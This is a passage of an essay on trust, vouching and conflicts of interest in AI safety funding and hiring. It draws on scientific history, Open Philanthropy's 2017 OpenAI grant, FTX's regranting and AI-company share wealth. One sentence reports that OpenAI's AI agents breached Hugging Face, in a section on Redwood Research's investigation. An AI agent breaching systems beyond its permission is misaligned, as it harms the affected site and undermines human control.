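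The test can miss capture if applied only to individuals. Suppose a company hires only safety researchers who already think its approach is sensible. None of them would change their minds if the company's interest changed, so each would pass. But the company hired according to its interest, and grantmakers call these researchers because of their job titles.

### When an eminent scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used the deaths of leading scientists to find out whether such scientists keep others out of their fields. A powerful scientist's death removes a reason to defer to her without changing the quality of anyone else's ideas.

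The researchers began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that came from one of these scientists' laboratories in the last five years of the scientist's life, the researchers used an algorithm to find other papers on the same topic, and treated each set as a small field. The algorithm matched papers by their titles, abstracts and keywords, without using citations or collaborations. The researchers then compared these 3,076 fields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

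After a death, papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the increase had made up for the loss. Most of the new papers came from people who had done little or no work in the field before, rather than from the scientist's old competitors. The newcomers worked on the field's main questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere. Their papers were also unusually influential. The number in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise.

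Few of the scientists could have blocked anyone directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH funding panel and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous figure, and the increase was indeed larger after the deaths of the most cited scientists.

Close-knit circles may have kept outsiders away even after an eminent scientist died. The researchers measured how often a scientist's co-authors had also written with each other, which is a form of closure. Among fields that had lost an especially eminent scientist, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% where closure was low and 7% where it was high. That difference could easily be due to chance, although outsiders' papers also rose less in fields whose members shared more of the same ideas, by two separate measures.

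The study suggests capture but doesn't prove it, because it counted papers, not endorsements. Some outsiders may have asked for support and failed to get it, while others may never have asked. The co-authors may have written less because they had lost a gifted partner, not a patron. The newcomers also didn't publish more overall, so their new papers replaced work in other fields.

In a 2015 draft, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They dropped this judgement from the published version and declined to draw policy conclusions, partly because gatekeeping might help a young field build on shared methods.

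### The amyloid dispute

Alzheimer's researchers have argued for years about whether an established group held back their field. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, the disease begins when a protein fragment called beta-amyloid builds up in the brain.

In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed scientists with other theories of Alzheimer's disease for the news site STAT. They told her that believers in amyloid had kept rival ideas out of leading journals, grants and conferences. One said she was advised to pretend her proposal was about amyloid. By then a long series of drugs aimed at amyloid had failed. In 2022 Charles Piller reported in *Science* that images in an influential 2006 paper on one form of amyloid appeared to have been doctored. The paper was retracted two years later.

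Defenders of the hypothesis point to genetics. Some inherited mutations that affect amyloid cause Alzheimer's early in life, and a rare variant that reduces amyloid seems to protect people. Neither finding depends on the retracted paper. In a 2022 trial with 1,795 participants, lecanemab, a drug that clears amyloid, slowed patients' decline by 27% over 18 months. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which critics think is too small for most patients to notice.

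The trial suggests that amyloid matters, but it doesn't show whether other theories got a fair hearing. Begley herself wrote that the amyloid camp was neither organised nor nefarious, and that its members believed they were taking the surest route to a treatment. Nobody has established whether they would have supported equally good proposals on other theories if their own careers hadn't depended on amyloid. The interviews can't show this, because most of the people who judged the rejected proposals to be good had written those proposals themselves.

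### One funder for most of a field

A dominant funder can influence endorsements without asking for anything. If most of the people who vouch for others in a field hope for a grant from that funder, they may hesitate to tell another donor that one of the funder's favourite projects is poor.

In AI safety, that funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. His estimate covers AI safety as a whole, excludes company and government spending, and is now two years old.

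The opening post of *Criticism Thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleged that close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff were almost necessary for substantial technical alignment funding. It listed four organisations in the San Francisco area and claimed that leaders of three were, or had been, in a relationship with one of the funder's grantmakers.

Another user replied with a list of the funder's large alignment grants from 2021 and 2022. Professors at many universities had received $14.4 million, while one of the three organisations had received only $265,000, but another of the three was the largest recipient, with about $20 million. A further reply pointed out that working on alignment could itself lead to both the friendships and the grants. Because grantmakers' friends are not randomly assigned, as Spain's examiners were, it is hard to tell whether the friendships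 influenced the grants.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

One grant is easier to examine because the funder published its reasons together with its staff's personal ties. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the money. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and the funder responded with the larger proposal.

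At the end of the explanation, the funder disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The advisers' jobs may matter more than the shared house. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading AI company and thought, based "in large part" on its technical advisers' views, that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates. At least two of its technical advisers worked for one of the candidates. However, the funder didn't specify which advisers' views it relied on, and it also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations.

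All of this is on record, but the claim that the relationships caused the grant is only an inference. To test it, we would need an equally promising company whose researchers Karnofsky hardly knew, and there was no good comparison because Google already owned DeepMind. The funder also had a serious argument for the grant. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. That was a good prediction about OpenAI, although living with its researchers may have made it easier to believe.

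It is harder to say whether the partnership made AI safer. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which by then included former Open Philanthropy employee Helen Toner, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more of a business, according to a New York Times article quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026).

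A defender could say the grant gave people concerned about safety several years of influence at a leading AI company, while a critic could say it gave money and respectability to a company those people couldn't control. Neither result would show why the funder made the grant, because either could follow from a captured decision or an honest one.

The personal ties outlasted the partnership. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz was one of its first investors, and Karnofsky joined its staff in 2025.

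### Jobs, access and shares

AI companies employ many of the people whom grantmakers would like to consult, and many others hope to work at one. A nonprofit researcher who may apply to a company next year has a reason not to call its safety team weak. Some experiments need a model that the company hasn't released, or records that only its staff can see, and an evaluator who annoys the company may not get access next time.

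Shares can discourage criticism more directly. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign even though he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company released former staff from the promise.

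The contract documents an attempt to influence what people said, whatever OpenAI's motive. A grantmaker who called former employees during those years might have heard praise from some and nothing from others, without learning that the silent ones had signed an agreement. Owning shares can have a milder effect of this kind even without a contract, because shareholders lose money if bad news about the company spreads.

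### Philanthropy that depends on a share price

By autumn 2026, much of the new money nonprofits hoped for was in AI company shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and so far only Anthropic has.

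Anthropic began trading on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed that day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. OpenAI had already ruled out a listing in 2026. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, and has lowered the valuation it is seeking from investors to $1.25 trillion, down from at least $1.4 trillion.

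Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued that portion at $112 billion at the offer price. On the first day, the shares rose to almost $115, then fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon. That fall cut the pledge's value by roughly $27 billion. The pledge is also "voluntary, revocable", according to the headline of Canelakes (2026).

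Employees may also become important donors. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*), but Pollard reports that many can't sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027. Much of the money may therefore depend on the share price several months from now.

Anthropic is also setting up a fund of its own. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If that baseline were the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price, a 50% rise could increase the fund from $75 billion to about $158 billion. Anthropic will own the fund outright, but has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

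Nobody knows how much of this will go to alignment. Donors may prefer global health or animal welfare, and Anthropic's main example for its fund was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. But even the hope of a donation creates an interest. An Anthropic employee could now be an applicant's former colleague, her referee, her next employer and her donor. Each of these relationships gives the applicant a reason to be polite if another funder asks what she thinks of Anthropic's safety research.

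It isn't always clear which findings an interested party would prefer. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds with a $36 million grant, to help investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Coefficient Giving's main backer has money in Anthropic, so the funder might gain if Redwood embarrassed OpenAI, a rival. It might also lose if the report frightened investors away from AI companies in general. Neither possible motive is evidence that the funding affected what Redwood found.

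Moskovitz has also spoken against his own financial interest. He has repeatedly said on social media that he worries Anthropic, and AI in general, is advancing too fast for society to control.

### Disclosure, more funders and entangled experts

People who accept that these interests exist often say that disclosing them is enough, and some arithmetic supports this. Suppose again that one candidate in ten is excellent. A voucher works for a company, and half the candidates do work that suits the company while the other half do work that could embarrass it. He is too generous to the first half and too harsh to the second.

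| | Work suits the company | Work could embarrass it |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent candidates he endorses | 95% | 50% |
| Other candidates he endorses | 60% | 5% |
| Chance that an endorsed candidate is excellent | 15% | 53% |
| Chance that a refused candidate is excellent | 1.4% | 5.5% |

A grantmaker who doesn't know where the voucher works, or which candidates suit his company, would give every endorsed candidate a 20% chance. If she knows both, she can largely ignore his praise for work that suits the company and take his praise for work that goes against its interests very seriously. An endorsement against the voucher's interest is stronger evidence here than one from the strict voucher, which raised the chance to 31%.

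In practice, people don't fully correct for an interest they know about. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt that the other person had been warned. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

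Outsiders also can't correct for interests they never hear about. Five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees and removed most of the earlier disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explained that some disclosures had intruded unnecessarily on people's privacy. That concern is reasonable, especially for junior staff, but outsiders can no longer examine most grants as they can the one from 2017.

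Open Philanthropy kept its internal checks for conflicts of interest. According to a 2025 summary of its rules, grant investigators had to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might be involved in a grant. The funder's lawyers could then require the investigator to tell whoever approved the grant about the conflict, bring in an independent reviewer or step aside. Their decision depended partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer was available, and a small field often lacks one.

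Having several funders helps more directly, because a researcher who can offend one and still pay her rent is freer to be frank. But the funders need to have different interests. Five donors whose wealth is all in Anthropic shares may disagree about which applicant is best and still share a reason to dislike a study that could halve the share price. The new fortunes could therefore make researchers less dependent on Coefficient Giving but more dependent on AI companies.

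The hardest objection to answer is that the best-informed judges usually have a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy argued that excluding every grant with a personal connection would mean passing up some of its best opportunities, and Li's NIH study gives this some support. A person who has worked inside an AI company may be the only one who knows whether its safety team can block a product launch. It would be foolish not to ask her, but she could give evidence without having a vote, like an adviser to a hiring committee.

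### The charge of regulatory capture

Some political critics accuse the safety field itself of capture. Regulatory capture normally means that an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, warnings about AI lead to rules that a rich company can afford to follow and its smaller competitors can't.

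Bass (2026), in a broad attack posted on X, extended the charge to the nonprofits. He argued that METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, can't judge Anthropic independently because METR's funders depend on Good Ventures. By his figures, Good Ventures' Anthropic shares rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He added that the same money pays for journalism about the dangers of AI, so the network sells both the problem and the solution. He also said that its members all move between the same organisations.

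Dario Amodei answered Sacks in October 2025 by pointing out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic sold its models to many start-ups and had no reason to harm them. This is a good answer about start-ups but a weaker one about competitors just above the threshold. Among the nonprofits, METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them.

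Bass is right that funders, staff and companies overlap, which may give evaluators a reason to go easy on Anthropic. But he goes too far when he writes that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll", since a grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares isn't a salary from the company. Evidence of capture would be a result that METR softened or left out. Many people in the field called for regulation before Anthropic existed, when they had no shares in it to protect. Some of the critics also have a financial interest, since they invest in companies that would have to follow the rules.

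A fairly cheap version of the capture test could help settle the matter. Someone could write a safety report on an imaginary model and send it to evaluators, telling a random half that the model was Anthropic's and the other half that it was a competitor's. The evidence would be identical, so any consistent difference between the two groups' judgments would have to come from the developer's name. If evaluators whose funders owned Anthropic shares were more lenient when told the model was Anthropic's, and evaluators with other funders weren't, Bass would have a much stronger case.

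## When a trusted insider deceives the network

A candidate who lies is harder to guard against than a voucher with a conflict of interest. Somebody could look up the voucher's conflict, but the people who vouch for a liar may be sincere, well qualified and free of any such conflict.

Granovetter (1985), in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, argued that personal trust both discourages deception by insiders and makes it possible. Most people prefer to deal with someone they or a trusted friend have dealt with before, in that order, and go by general reputation only when they have nothing better. This is sensible, since a person who expects to meet us again has a reason to behave. But as Granovetter wrote, "the more complete the trust, the greater the potential gain from malfeasance." An accountant, for example, can embezzle only from an employer who lets him handle the accounts.

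Large frauds also need a team whose members trust each other. Granovetter's example comes from the diamond trade, which is usually cited to illustrate honesty in a close-knit group. The owner of a diamond company was cheating a finance firm with invoices for imaginary sales, and he needed his accounting staff to do it. One of them agreed to testify against him, so in 1982 he hired someone to kill her and her assistant. The killer also shot three television technicians who came to their aid.

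Granovetter thought such betrayals were rare and credited personal relationships for this. He may be right, but a single betrayal can badly harm a small field.

### Klaus Fuchs, a good physicist and a spy

Klaus Fuchs had been a communist and anti-Nazi agitator in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. He became a physicist and worked in Bristol and Edinburgh. In 1940 Britain interned him as an enemy alien, then released him after distinguished scientists protested that his skills were going to waste.

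Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Birmingham, needed an assistant for his theoretical work on an atomic bomb, but most good theorists were busy. He later explained that he "knew and respected" Klaus Fuchs as a physicist from Fuchs's work at Bristol, according to Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*. Officials hesitated over security clearance and told Peierls to tell Fuchs as little as possible, but Fuchs started work in May 1941. According to *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post by an independent researcher on the blog Coldspur, full clearance took several more months, and some staff at MI5, the British security service, were later horrified by how careless the ministries had been.

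In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the police that Fuchs was a communist, and the claim reached MI5. But Nazi officials said that about many of their opponents, and MI5 saw no sign that he was politically active in Britain. By 1942 he had volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union.

Fuchs went to the United States with a British team in 1943 and later worked at Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, accepted an assurance that British security had cleared the whole team. Nobody seems to have told him about the earlier hesitation, and in 1944 a British officer advised against mentioning Fuchs's "proclivities" to the Americans. In 1947, the US Atomic Energy Commission cleared Fuchs for another visit 16 days after a British official wrote to request it.

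Michael Serpell, an MI5 officer, argued in 1946 that Fuchs's political quietness didn't make him any less dangerous. His colleagues ignored him, but probability supports his point. If nine in ten loyal refugees and nine in ten spies would work hard and keep out of politics, then that behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1, and ten colleagues could have testified to years of it without changing the probability that Fuchs was a spy.

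Skill at physics is much harder to fake than loyalty. Peierls could check Fuchs's calculations, and he judged them correctly. Fuchs went on to head the theoretical physics department at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. Officials who needed to know about his loyalty had little to go on except the word of scientists who knew about his competence.

Even people close to Fuchs didn't detect his deception. He lodged with the Peierls family in Birmingham, and at Los Alamos he talked almost every night with Richard Feynman. Feynman told the FBI that Fuchs would probably consider him his closest friend there. They discussed politics and security, but Feynman couldn't remember Fuchs's views on either. Many years later, at a Christmas party, Peierls told the physicist Frank Close, "You never can tell," as Close recalls in Spyscape's *Atomic Spies, Part 1*.

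American codebreakers who had never met Fuchs exposed him. Working on intercepted Soviet messages in a programme called Venona, they found references to a source whose details matched his. He confessed after a series of interviews with MI5, and on 1 March 1950 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), an article on the British government's history blog.

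### Jan Hendrik Schön and the missing witnesses

Jan Hendrik Schön was a young physicist at Bell Labs, the American industrial laboratory that had invented the transistor. By 2001 he was publishing a new paper about every eight days. The breakthroughs he reported included a transistor made from a single molecule and a plastic that conducted electricity without resistance. In 2002 the laboratory asked five scientists to investigate 25 of his papers, which had 20 co-authors in total.

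Neither those co-authors nor anyone else had seen him obtain any of his most important results. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, found that others had supplied materials but that Schön had made the devices, measured them and processed the data almost entirely alone. He had kept no systematic laboratory records. He had deleted nearly all the raw data, reportedly because his computer was short of memory. No working devices survived, because he had damaged them, thrown them away or lost them to accidents in transit.

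A reader who saw several respected names on a paper could easily have thought that several people could vouch for its measurements. But a colleague who had grown the crystals could vouch only for the crystals, and relied on Schön for the rest, like everybody else. Beasley and colleagues noted that co-authors implicitly endorse a paper's validity. They cleared all 20 co-authors of misconduct and thought that nearly all had met their responsibilities. They left one case open because scientists had never agreed on how much a co-author should check.

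Other laboratories tried to repeat Schön's experiments and failed. Those failures should have counted against him, but Western groups had also failed for about twenty years to match Moscow's sapphire measurements, which were correct. The Russian physicist took a crystal to Glasgow and measured it while the Scots watched, but nobody got Schön to do anything similar.

Managers at Bell Labs heard about problems in Jan Hendrik Schön's work in the autumn of 2001 but attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*. *Nature* also declined to publish a letter before the case became public, according to EBSCO's summary. In April and May 2002, physicists including Lydia Sohn at Princeton, Charles Lieber at Harvard and Paul McEuen noticed the same data in papers about different experiments.

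The copied noise was especially damaging. Every real measurement varies slightly at random, so two experiments may produce curves of the same shape but with different noise. Suppose a curve has 30 points, and noise can push each one to any of ten equally likely levels. The chance that a second experiment reproduces the whole pattern is 1 in 10³⁰. Schön could say he had sent in the wrong graph by mistake, but each new match made that excuse less believable.

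Anyone with library access could have made this comparison without visiting Bell Labs or judging Schön's character. The committee eventually found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined, including some in which Schön used mathematical functions in place of real data.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and Elon Musk's question

In March 2022 William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, texted Elon Musk to suggest a joint effort to buy Twitter with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Musk first asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's wealth at about $24 billion, according to *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer* (Bove, 2022).

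Musk then asked, "You vouch for him?" MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was "very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well". A few messages later, he mentioned that he was advising Bankman-Fried's foundation. The next month a Morgan Stanley banker, Michael Grimes, also vouched for Bankman-Fried, calling him an "ultra genius". Musk asked Grimes whether Bankman-Fried had $3 billion available in cash. This was a better question than the one he had asked MacAskill, because he could have checked the answer against a document. Bankman-Fried was not among the eventual investors.

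MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since 2013, when Bankman-Fried was a student and MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job and give the money away. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023) reports that at least three people warned MacAskill about him in 2018 and 2019. People from Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, also warned Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund at Bankman-Fried's foundation, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

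The warnings came in the weeks before and the months after an April 2018 revolt at Alameda, in which four managers confronted Bankman-Fried and offered to buy him out. In a document they prepared for the meeting, they accused him of misreporting numbers and wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to go, so they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. One of them, Naia Bouscal, told TIME that the firm hadn't known how much money it had. By her account, MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side.

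MacAskill (2024) disputes this in *Personal reflections on FTX*. He writes that he heard about the conflict only afterwards, had no view about who was right, and was more in touch with people who had left or reduced their investment. He remembers them describing Bankman-Fried as reckless and a bad manager, whereas TIME's sources say they had warned about his honesty. None of them had predicted a fraud against customers, which prosecutors say began in 2019, after the revolt.

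MacAskill discounted the complaints mainly because of what happened next. The people who left had expected Alameda to fail, but it and FTX seemed enormously successful, and leading investors put money into FTX. The investor closest to the dispute had kept some money in Alameda. Several of those who had left also thought they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. One of them wrote that saying anything more negative would have seemed like a failure to learn from events.

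This reasoning mixes up two predictions. Bankman-Fried's success was evidence that he wouldn't ruin the firm, but hardly evidence that he was honest. Suppose the warnings had left someone 30% sure that he was dishonest. If an honest founder has a 5% chance of appearing so successful, and a dishonest one has a 10% chance because he can invent some of his success, that apparent success should raise the 30% to 46%.

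The investors, the former colleagues and the forecasters were also looking at the same apparent success, so their agreement added little evidence. In March 2022, users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimated a 1.3% chance that FTX would default on customers' money that year.

In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, which showed that much of its wealth was in a token FTX had created. Customers hurried to withdraw their money and FTX couldn't pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. An insider told Fortune (2022) that the books were "a nightmare". A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

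### How grants spread one donor's standing

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with the aim of improving humanity's long-term prospects, and AI safety was one of its main focus areas. TIME counted more than $160 million in grants to effective altruist causes in under nine months. About $33 million of that went to three organisations connected to MacAskill.

The fund also used regranting, giving chosen individuals a budget to award to others on their own judgement. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (leopold and Beckstead, 2022) announced 21 initial regrantors, who typically had between $250,000 and a few million dollars each to spend in about six months.

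A regrantor vouches for a project to the fund and, usually without meaning to, vouches for the fund to the project. If each of the 21 regrantors had backed ten projects, 210 recipients would have taken Bankman-Fried's money from somebody they knew and respected. Few would have felt a need to look into him, especially as the fund's staff included well-known people from their own community.

The recipients' acceptance then looked like further evidence in his favour. MacAskill says he was reassured partly because some former Alameda staff with old grievances had taken grants from the fund, advised it or become regrantors. A commenter called huw replied that this was "completely meaningless", because anyone who stayed on good terms with FTX also stayed close to its money. That goes a little too far, because some former staff kept a large part of their own savings on the exchange, which they would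 not have done just to stay on good terms. But huw is right about the grants, which people had a strong reason to accept whatever they thought of the donor.

The FTX Future Fund's team, including Beckstead and MacAskill, resigned on 10 November 2022. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Projects that had not vouched for anyone lost money they had been counting on.

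On 23 November 2026 Nathan Young asked on LessWrong what people had done wrong in the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, to which he thought the field might be returning (Young 2026, *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*). In the discussion, he argued that Open Philanthropy should have paid for investigations of Bankman-Fried and of its own donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, however awkward that would have been. Austin Chen of Manifund, a charity that also runs regranting, thought the major errors were omissions. He suggested an "AI safety court" that would hear allegations and publish its reasoning.

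Chen also questioned the Future Fund's decision to keep regrantors' names private. He respected the aim of not distorting how people behaved, but doubted that secrecy had achieved it. Young had heard that groups of friends performed for regrantors anyway, and that one regrantor had given money to people he or she found attractive. These are second-hand stories from a conversation between two people, so we can't tell from them how common such behaviour was. But secrecy can give a regrantor's friends an advantage. They may guess who has the money when strangers can't, and a regrantor whose name is secret has less of a reputation to lose by favouring them.

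### Why the warnings stopped

In each case somebody replaced an alarming explanation with a more ordinary one. People assumed that Schön was sloppy, that Fuchs had outgrown his politics, and that Alameda's founders had quarrelled as founders often do. Each was a good guess on its own, because sloppy scientists and quarrelling founders are far more common than frauds.

Suppose a field trusts 1,000 people, 10 of whom are seriously deceiving it. Eight of the deceivers and 99 of the 990 honest people attract a serious complaint. A person who attracts a complaint then has a 7.5% chance of being a deceiver, so a decision-maker who dismisses it will usually be right. Three independent complaints about the same person would raise the chance to 84%. MacAskill heard from at least three people, but their complaints seem to have come largely from the same dispute, so together they were probably stronger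 evidence than one independent complaint but weaker than three.

Complaints add up like this only if they reach the same person. Jonas V, commenting on MacAskill's post, recalled that in November 2021 he had estimated a 10% annual risk that FTX customers would lose money, though he expected hacking or bad investments, not fraud. He had also heard that FTX was spending recklessly and propping up the price of its own tokens. He told all this to one person, who later turned out to have forgotten most of it. Others were busy, or worried about sharing sensitive information. Jonas V thinks MacAskill heard little of this, partly because people saw MacAskill as a supporter of Bankman-Fried.

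Once someone has publicly vouched for a candidate, people may be less willing to tell him bad news about that candidate. The voucher whose opinion matters most can therefore be among the last to hear of a problem, and he may honestly report that nobody has complained to him lately.

It was also unclear who was responsible for hearing concerns. Jonas V took some of his to the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he says had too few resources. Another commenter pointed out that the team mostly dealt with problems between people, and said they wouldn't have expected it to judge whether a company was well run.

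Some people kept quiet because they were afraid. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's influence discouraged people who wanted jobs in the movement from speaking out, and another source claimed that he had threatened to destroy critics. But Ben West, who left Alameda in 2018, writes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that Bankman-Fried didn't mind him telling recruits not to join, and that his severance agreement let him criticise the firm. Both accounts may be true, since a warning to one recruit was much less of a threat to Bankman-Fried than a warning to a major donor.

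Warnings can also be easy to dismiss because of who gives them. MI5 first heard about Fuchs from a Nazi consul. Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder and perhaps its founder's loudest critic, had made enemies when she ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, so some leaders distrusted her. In both cases, listeners could have checked the claim without first judging the source.

### Friends, workmates and records

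Funders and employers can know a candidate well and still be deceived. Fuchs had friends at Los Alamos and a home with his supervisor's family, and MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried for nine years. The social collateral model gives some support for getting to know candidates better, since stronger relationships give a borrower more to lose. But the model assumes that everyone sees a betrayal, and a successful deceiver keeps his friends because they don't find out.

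Working closely with someone is a better way to judge whether to trust them than being their friend, provided the work lets colleagues see what matters. Alameda's managers needed only a few months to decide that Bankman-Fried was dangerous, because they had tried to make sense of the accounts. A co-author who insisted on watching Schön take a measurement might have saved other laboratories years of work. Peierls worked more closely with Fuchs than almost anyone, but they worked together on physics, and Fuchs did his spying elsewhere.

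Outside records eventually exposed all three men. The codebreakers had intercepted messages, the physicists had published graphs, and FTX's customers had a leaked balance sheet. In each case, people could read the evidence without the deceiver's permission and without trusting anyone who knew him.

Records are useful only when someone looks at them with the right question in mind, though. MI5 already had a file on Fuchs. FTX had audited accounts, but nobody had asked its auditors to examine its internal controls, according to a commenter on West's post. The records also came to light only after Fuchs had been spying for at least seven years and the fraud at FTX had been going on for about three. They are better evidence for how to catch a deceiver than for how to keep one out.

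MacAskill now thinks that pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried would have helped a little, and that knowing FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer would have helped a lot more. A donor's adviser could have asked about all three in one email. West likewise prefers checks that happen by default, because a check that starts only after enough people become suspicious depends on warnings reaching them. Routine checks are also less insulting, since a scientist whose laboratory asks everyone to keep raw data has no reason to think her colleagues doubt her.

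### The endorsements nobody investigates

Famous scandals are a misleading sample. If a colleague notices in the first month that a student has invented data, and the student quietly leaves, no committee writes a report. Close colleagues may therefore catch more deceivers, and catch them earlier, than these three cases suggest.

Sound endorsements leave even less evidence to study. Groves accepted the same British assurance for about two dozen people who went to Los Alamos, and Fuchs is the only one known to have been a spy. A stricter rule against scientists with doubtful backgrounds would have kept Fuchs out, but it could also have excluded Peierls, who was born in Germany and had a Russian wife. In 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch, another refugee, wrote the memorandum that persuaded the British government an atomic bomb was practical.

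In the example with 1,000 trusted people, a field that expelled everyone who attracted a serious complaint would remove 99 honest people along with 8 of the 10 deceivers. If it instead checked the accounts or raw data of all 107, each honest person would lose only an afternoon.

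## Vouching in alignment hiring

Checks like these apply to people who have already been hired. An alignment employer first has to choose among applicants, sometimes several hundred for one job, and has never met most of them. Researchers now usually enter the field through a fellowship, which pays them to work under an experienced mentor for a few months.

The MATS programme received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Language models removed the weakest applications and scored the rest against written criteria, which left 804 people for the mentors to consider. The mentors ranked 189 of them as people they might take. This count comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of analyses of five cohorts. Many fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

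Fellows often stay in the field. MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in it, and Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* reports that about 70% of its recent fellows are on funded extensions. These are the programmes' own figures, and people this able and motivated might have found such work anyway.

Other people get in without a fellowship. Employers ask their staff and the fellowship programmes to recommend candidates, and they also advertise posts, usually with a work test and references. One advertised job received 670 applications. People who don't do research have fewer ways in, because almost all entry programmes target researchers, as *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised* points out. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes personal connections as their most promising route.

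### How a mentor becomes a voucher

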